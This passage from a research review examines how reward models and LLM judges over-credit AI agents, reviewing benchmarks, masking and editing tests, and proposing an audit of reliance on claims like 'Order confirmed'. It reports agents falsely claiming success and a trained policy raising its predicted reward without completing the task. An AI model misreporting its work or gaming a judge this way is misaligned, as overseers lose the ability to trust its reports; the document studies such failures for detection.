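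Later work reuses this design. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, a model that judges only content should score well in all three groups. *SteerRM* shows why an audit needs separate accuracy figures for each group. Suppressing format-related features raised accuracy by 3.4 to 10.3 points when the wrong answer had the better format, but lowered it by 5.1 points on average when the correct answer did. That loss suggests the method worked, because format had been helping the models in the second group.

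*BiasReducer* (2026) adds a test set of 1,000 natural discordant pairs from a public chatbot comparison site. In each pair, one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but the user preferred the shorter one. The answers were not rewritten, so they have no traces of a rewriter. However, the user's choice is a weaker standard than a checked answer because users can be misled too.

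A reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench may also help predict how well policies trained on it perform. In a small comparison, RM-Bench accuracy had a correlation of 0.55 with policy performance (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench accuracy (p = 0.51). Neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level.

The same layout would work for an outcome indicator. An auditor could write the correct and the incorrect answer with and without "all tests pass", which gives four comparisons per prompt. The most informative one pairs a correct answer that lacks the phrase with an incorrect answer that includes it.

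### Withholding the indicator

Deleting a sentence usually leaves ordinary text, so masking text mostly avoids the problem that unfamiliar black rectangles cause in images. Deletion also seems to work better than telling a judge to ignore the information. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested remedies for the effect of the earlier score, using one judge on one task. Neither a warning to disregard the history nor a request to reason step by step reduced the effect.

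They also tested a company's classification task whose correct labels came from people. Showing the judge an earlier wrong label blocked 48% of error corrections and changed 10% of correct judgments to the wrong label shown. A warning helped somewhat in this experiment, but a developer who doesn't need the earlier label can leave it out.

In *The Silent Judge*, answers from an "unknown" source did worst, so replacing an author's name with "unknown" introduces a new cue. Removing the author field from every answer avoids this, for the same reason that a mask should look identical in every recording.

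Withholding the reference answer makes a judge depend on its own knowledge. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had judges answer each question first and use their own answer as the reference. This made them much better at spotting wrong answers when they knew the right one, but they did worse than before when their own answer was wrong, because they penalised correct answers that disagreed with it. A developer who hides the reference to test whether a judge can assess the work should therefore first check how many of the questions the judge can answer.

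### Gaps in the list

These studies cover prompted judges much better than reward models that return one score per answer.

| Indicator | Prompted judges | Reward models that score one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier score | Tested, but only with low scores | Not tested |
| Majority opinion | Tested | Usual wording doesn't apply |
| "Correct code" | Tested | No separate result |
| "All tests pass" | Not tested | Not tested |
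| Declared confidence | Tested | Tested |
| Named author | Tested | Not tested |
| Invented citation | Tested | Tested |
| Reference answer | Tested by swapping it | Usually not in the input |

"Correct code" is the closest of these to "all tests pass", but it is only an opinion, while "all tests pass" describes evidence that may exist. To test the second claim fairly, an auditor would need to know whether anyone ran the tests and what the results were.

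### Training on edited pairs

Edited answers can also serve as training data. Zhou and colleagues trained judges on rejected answers to which they had added cues such as an assertive tone or invented authority. This greatly reduced the biases and largely preserved ordinary accuracy. But the training and the test used the same list of cues, so the result doesn't show how the judges would handle cues that weren't on the list.

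*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* presents Crome, a method that tries to avoid the need for such a list. A language model first names the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of these qualities, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Since neither answer is relevant to that question, their remaining differences, such as length or tone, should not affect the reward. These pairs use the same loss as tie training.

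The Crome team trained reward models on a public preference dataset and tested them on *reWordBench* (2025), which alters RewardBench answers with paraphrases, extra punctuation, irrelevant text and other changes that don't affect which answer is better. Crome's training included none of these changes. Its best version beat the comparison models on 21 of the 23 types of change and by up to 9.1 percentage points overall.

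The benefit extended to cues the team hadn't edited, but much of it came from higher overall accuracy. Crome's accuracy still fell by 19.8% from the unchanged answers to the changed ones, while the accuracy of RRM, an earlier method for making reward models robust, fell by 21.5%. Crome also did slightly worse than RRM on the difficult chat questions in several of the comparisons.

An overall score on these changes doesn't show whether Crome reduces reliance on a claim of success. The ties should teach a reward model to ignore "I have checked this" when the answer is irrelevant to the question. They don't directly teach it to ignore the same sentence in a relevant but wrong answer, where a false claim does the most harm. Training on correct and incorrect answers with the claim added to each would address that case directly.

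## Which of these tests work on reward models that score agents?

A judge that grades an answer can read all of it, but the trajectory given to an agent's judge often doesn't include the result of the agent's work. The trajectory also mixes evidence of that result with the agent's own description of it.

### What a judge of agents sees

| Channel | Who can write to it | Does it show the outcome? |
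|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | The software draws them, but the agent chooses what is on screen | Shows the visible part |
| Tool results | The program the agent called, or the agent itself if it can edit that program | Usually only reports it, but shows it if the tool reads back the saved record |
| Actions | The agent chooses them and a log records them | Shows what the agent tried, not whether it worked |
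| Reasoning | The agent | Only reports it |
| Closing message | The agent | Only reports it, unless the user asked for an answer |

If a user asks for the price of a flight, the agent's closing message contains the answer, so a judge can't grade the attempt without it. For most other tasks, an auditor can delete the message without removing any of the agent's work.

Screenshots are better evidence than the agent's words, but they can also mislead. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the hidden state of a computer, such as its files and databases, from what appears on screen. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) gives the example of an agent that types the correct formula into a spreadsheet and closes the window before the file is saved. Every screenshot looks right, but the task has failed. Other errors are visible but tiny, such as when an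 agent types two values into one cell instead of two neighbouring cells (*OpenComputer*, 2026).

### How many failures get through

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark, showed that judges accept many failed attempts. It tested 12 judges on 1,302 expert-labelled attempts at web tasks. About three in ten of the attempts accepted by the most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had failed (69.8% precision). The scripted checks that came with the tasks were more precise (83.8%) but recognised only 55.9% of the successes.

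*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 vision-language judges on 1,019 attempts at tasks on websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows. Three people labelled each attempt, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. Each judge read the agent's reasoning and actions for every step, but saw only the last five screenshots and had no tools. The paper also includes a hard set of 284 attempts, mostly ones the labellers had disagreed on. The table gives percentages for six of the judges.

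| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Successes accepted, hard set | Failures caught, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 66.3 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0 | 92.2 | 30.2 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.7 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 69.0 | 90.7 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8 | 46.3 | 98.8 | 1.5 |

On the full set, the false-pass rate was 11% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 54% for Qwen3-VL-30B. On the hard set, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted almost every attempt, and Claude Opus 4.8 had an overall accuracy of 69.7%. Since 70% of the attempts in the hard set are failures, a judge that rejected every attempt would have been about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8.

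Across all judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one. The full set has 579 failures and 440 successes, so equal error rates on both would give a ratio of only 1.3 to one. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an unfinished task, typically one the agent claimed to have finished. Reliance on the agent's claim would produce this pattern, but so would difficulty recognising unfinished work in five screenshots.

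Long attempts seem especially hard to judge. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Sun and colleagues found that judges' accuracy fell from 76% to 57% when attempts exceeded 16 steps, and the false-pass rate rose from 20% to 37%.

### Is it the agent's words?

To find out what the judges used, Sun and colleagues removed or changed parts of the input.

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that flipped |
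|---|---|---|
| Fewer or different screenshots | Under 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| Reasoning removed, actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Reasoning and actions removed | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Same input, judge sampled again | Little change | 6–9% |

They conclude that judges follow the agent's narrative more than the screen, and that this makes them lenient. The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Removing the reasoning flipped only slightly more verdicts than sampling the same judge again, and accuracy fell, so the reasoning was useful on average. Most of the accuracy loss came from removing the actions, which record what the agent did rather than what it said it did. The screenshot tests always left some screenshots in place. The averages also combine wrong acceptances with wrong rejections, so they don't show whether judges would be less lenient without the agent's words.

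Lù and colleagues went further and removed the final page from the input to a judge based on GPT-4o mini. With both a screenshot and a text version of the page, 62.1% of the attempts the judge accepted were successful. With neither, the figure was 60.7%, although the judge recognised fewer successes (73.9% instead of 81.7%). Including the page therefore made this judge's acceptances barely more reliable. That is worrying, but the result comes from one small model that is now old.

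Editing gives more direct evidence of reliance. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that editing an agent's reasoning text can change judges' verdicts even when its actions and screens stay the same. But in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, the closing message had no measurable effect on the three judges of code repairs. So an auditor can't assume that a result for one judge, task and channel will hold for another.

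### Stricter judges

One remedy is to give the judge better criteria. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricForge, which starts with a general set of written criteria and tests them on labelled attempts. It then gives a language model the attempts that the judge got wrong, together with their true outcomes, and the model rewrites the criteria. The judge, a model with 7 billion parameters, doesn't change.

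On 52 failed customer-service attempts, false passes fell from nine (17.3%) to six (11.5%). This is a reduction of a third, though the paper describes it as "roughly half as often". In one of the three attempts that the judge no longer passed, the booking tool had returned an error about the payment amount, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The new criteria directed the judge to check whether the agent had completed the request.

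Three attempts are too few to establish an improvement, and the gain in agreement with the true outcomes was not significant (p = 0.248). With either set of criteria, the judge accepted only two of the ten successful attempts, and its AUROC was about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. A judge that rejected everything would have had no false passes. On 47 failed shopping attempts, the new criteria reduced false passes only from 23 to 22.

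Training can also make a judge stricter without making it better at telling successes from failures. Sun and colleagues trained a judge with 9 billion parameters on almost 100,000 examples, with a final stage that concentrated on false claims of success. The share of failures it caught rose from 59.9% to 86.0%, while the share of successes it accepted fell from 98.9% to 86.6%. The measure $d'$ from the section on text, which shows how well a judge tells successes from failures regardless of how strict it is, fell from about 2.5 to 2.2. The change was still an improvement, because the original judge accepted far too many failed attempts.

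### Judges that check the result

A judge can also inspect the computer after the agent has finished. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 516 labelled attempts at search, file, database and office tasks. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final state, then let the judge explore it with tools. Tools raised the F1 score of a judge based on GPT-5 mini from 59.0 to 72.4, and that of a judge based on DeepSeek V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. With GPT-5 mini, the gain was 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but only 2 points on database tasks, perhaps because the agent's own queries already showed much of the database. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, scored 75.1 without tools, which is higher than GPT-5 mini's score with them.

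In an example from *VeriCUA* (2026), a user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips and wrongly reported success. Two judges accepted the attempt, but a third read the device's media store and found the extra clips. The evaluator in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) also inspects the original device or sandbox while it is still running, using fresh screenshots and read-only commands. Live inspection avoids the risk that a replay ends in a different state.

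Sometimes the evidence is in the trajectory, but far from the end. *AgentHorizon* (2026) describes a 115-step attempt in which the agent at some point drew a pentagon instead of a triangle. The benchmark compares judges that receive a fixed version of the record with judges that can search all of it.

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) separated the two kinds of evidence by using one judge that read only the trajectory and another that could examine only the final state. The judges looked for harm rather than task completion, but the design would work for either. The table gives the share of confirmed harms that each judge detected.

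| Judge | File and browser tasks (66 harms) | Other computer tasks (61 harms) |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 53% | 67% |
| Final state only | 91% | 64% |
| Harm reported by either | 94% | 77% |

A single judge that saw both the trajectory and the state did no better than the two separate judges combined, and it missed more harms than the judge that saw only the state. On the tasks in the last column, it made about half as many tool calls, perhaps because the trajectory made further checks seem unnecessary. A developer could apply this result to task completion by running two separate judges and accepting an attempt only if both accept it.

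Checking only the final state can also miss problems. In one case, the judge couldn't tell whether the agent had deleted a file or the file had never existed. Comparing the final state with the initial one, as *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) does, would reveal the deletion. The state-only judge also wrongly flagged 14 of 86 harmless attempts, compared with 6 for the trajectory judge.

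In a small experiment, Setia and colleagues kept an agent's harmful commands and their results identical but varied how detailed a report they asked the agent to write. Asking for more detail had little effect on the trajectory judge, which detected the harm in three of six runs with a minimal report and four of six with a fuller one. When the task also described the actions as authorised, it detected the harm in only one of six, though the drop from four to one is not statistically significant. The state-only judge detected the harm in all six runs of every version, as expected, since it never saw the text.

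### What carries over from medicine

Stratified testing is easier for reward models that score agents, because a developer can run the same task with several agents until some succeed and others fail. For each file or database task, Shi and colleagues kept up to three successful and three failed attempts, which an auditor can compare. Failed attempts tend to be longer, so for the office tasks they deliberately included long successes and short failures.

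Cutting off the end of an agent's record also loses less information than in the sepsis studies, where an earlier cutoff left less data in each record. An agent's closing message comes after all its work, so removing it usually removes nothing else. But the agent may have made the same claim in its last reasoning step, so an auditor should also run the test with both removed.

Most methods that look inside a model need access to its weights, so an outside auditor can't use those on Claude, GPT or Gemini, but a developer who trains an open judge can.

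Screenshots are easier to edit cleanly than X-rays because an auditor can change the underlying data and let the application redraw the page, which avoids the traces that an image generator leaves. But an agent's later steps can depend on the edited one, a problem that X-rays don't have. Suppose an auditor changes the result of step 12 from "payment accepted" to "payment refused". If the agent opens the receipt at step 13, the record of the run now contradicts itself, and the judge may react to the contradiction. Rerunning the agent from step 12 keeps the record consistent, but the agent may then behave differently, so the two versions may differ in more than the payment.

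In software, an auditor can also change the real outcome while keeping the indicator the same. For example, the auditor can return a test shop to the moment before a purchase, make the payment fail, and attach the same closing message to both the successful and failed purchases. No clinic can run this test, because a doctor can't create a second version of a patient who has the same antibiotic prescription but no sepsis.

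Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, built the necessary replay tools for a different purpose, to test whether agents recover from their own mistakes. They start from a saved copy of the system, replay an agent's recorded actions up to a chosen step after the mistake, and let another agent continue. They turned off automatic updates and notifications, and had people check that the replays for their 1,216 test cases were consistent. Random changes in the environment can still make a replay diverge, so an auditor would need the same check.

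This test is fair only if the changed outcome leaves some evidence that the judge can see. If the shop loses the order but still displays a confirmation page, the two trajectories are identical. A judge that reads only the trajectory will accept both or reject both, whether or not it relies on the message.

Finally, reward models are harder to audit than medical diagnostic models because a policy adapts to the model that scores it, while a disease doesn't adapt to the model that diagnoses it. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut using success judgements from a vision-language model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. An audit of such a judge on attempts made before training can therefore become outdated.

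### A proposed audit

The proposed procedure below combines these tests, and its thresholds are illustrative. In the example, an agent has to buy an item from a test shop and may end its work with "Order confirmed". The true outcome is whether the shop's database contains the order.

1. **List the indicators.** Go through every channel and note what could report success and who can write it. In the shop, the list would include the closing message, similar claims in the reasoning, the confirmation page and the number of steps.
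2. **Score an indicator-only baseline.** Accept every attempt that ends with "Order confirmed", and report this rule's result beside the judge's on every metric, as the robot benchmark did with its clock.
3. **Collect discordant cases.** Search existing attempts for failures with the message and successes without it. Then take 400 attempts at different purchases, restore each to the moment before payment, and run it once normally and once with the payment refused. Finish both runs by opening the list of orders, so that the judge can see whether the order exists.
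4. **Run paired and control edits.** Remove the agent's reasoning after the payment step from all 800 records, so that it can't contradict the outcome. Make two copies of each record, one ending with "Order confirmed" and the other with a control message, "Session closed". This gives 1,600 records to judge.
5. **Mask each channel.** On the original attempts, remove the closing message, the reasoning, the tool results and the screenshots in turn, then all the agent's own words together. Report false passes and accepted successes separately.
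6. **Compare with the final state.** Check the database for every attempt, and have a person read the cases in which it disagrees with the judge. Scripted checks can be wrong too, as Lù's team found.
7. **Repeat after training.** Run steps 3 to 6 on new attempts from the trained policy, and count how many of its failures now end with "Order confirmed".

The decision rule uses the results of step 4. Among the $n = 400$ refused orders, let $b$ be the number that the judge accepts only with "Order confirmed", and $c$ the number that it accepts only with "Session closed". The message's effect on the false-pass rate and its approximate 95% interval are

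$$\frac{b-c}{n} \;\pm\; 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}$$

The judge passes if it meets two conditions. First, the whole interval for the message's effect must lie below 5 percentage points. Second, when both versions end with "Order confirmed", the judge must accept saved orders more often than refused ones, and the whole interval for that difference must lie at or above 70 percentage points. The second condition excludes a judge that accepts or rejects everything, which would show no reliance on the message but be useless.

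Suppose $b = 12$ and $c = 8$. The message raises the judge's false-pass rate by 1.0 point, with an interval from −1.2 to 3.2, so the judge meets the first condition. Suppose it also accepts 352 of the saved orders and 18 of the refused ones when both have the message. The difference is 83.5 points, with an interval of roughly 80 to 87, so the judge meets the second condition too. A judge with $b = 48$ and $c = 8$ fails because the message raises its false-pass rate by 10 points, with an interval from 6.5 to 13.5. If the interval for this increase includes 5 points, the auditor needs more attempts.

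The sample has to be this large because judges are inconsistent. Sun and colleagues found that sampling a judge again on the same input flipped 6% to 9% of its verdicts. If 8% of the pairs differ by chance alone, 400 attempts measure the message's effect to within about 2.8 points. With 100 attempts, the margin would be 5.5 points, so even a judge unaffected by the message would usually fail. Sun and colleagues report an average price of about 4.5 cents per attempt for GPT-5.5, so the 1,600 judgements would cost about $70.

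If a judge fails the audit, the developer can delete the agent's closing message before the judge reads the trajectory, as long as the user didn't ask for an answer. The developer then needs to audit the judge again with the same claim placed in the agent's reasoning, because the judge may rely on the claim there too. If the judge also fails that audit, the developer can remove all the agent's own words or use a judge that checks the order in the database.
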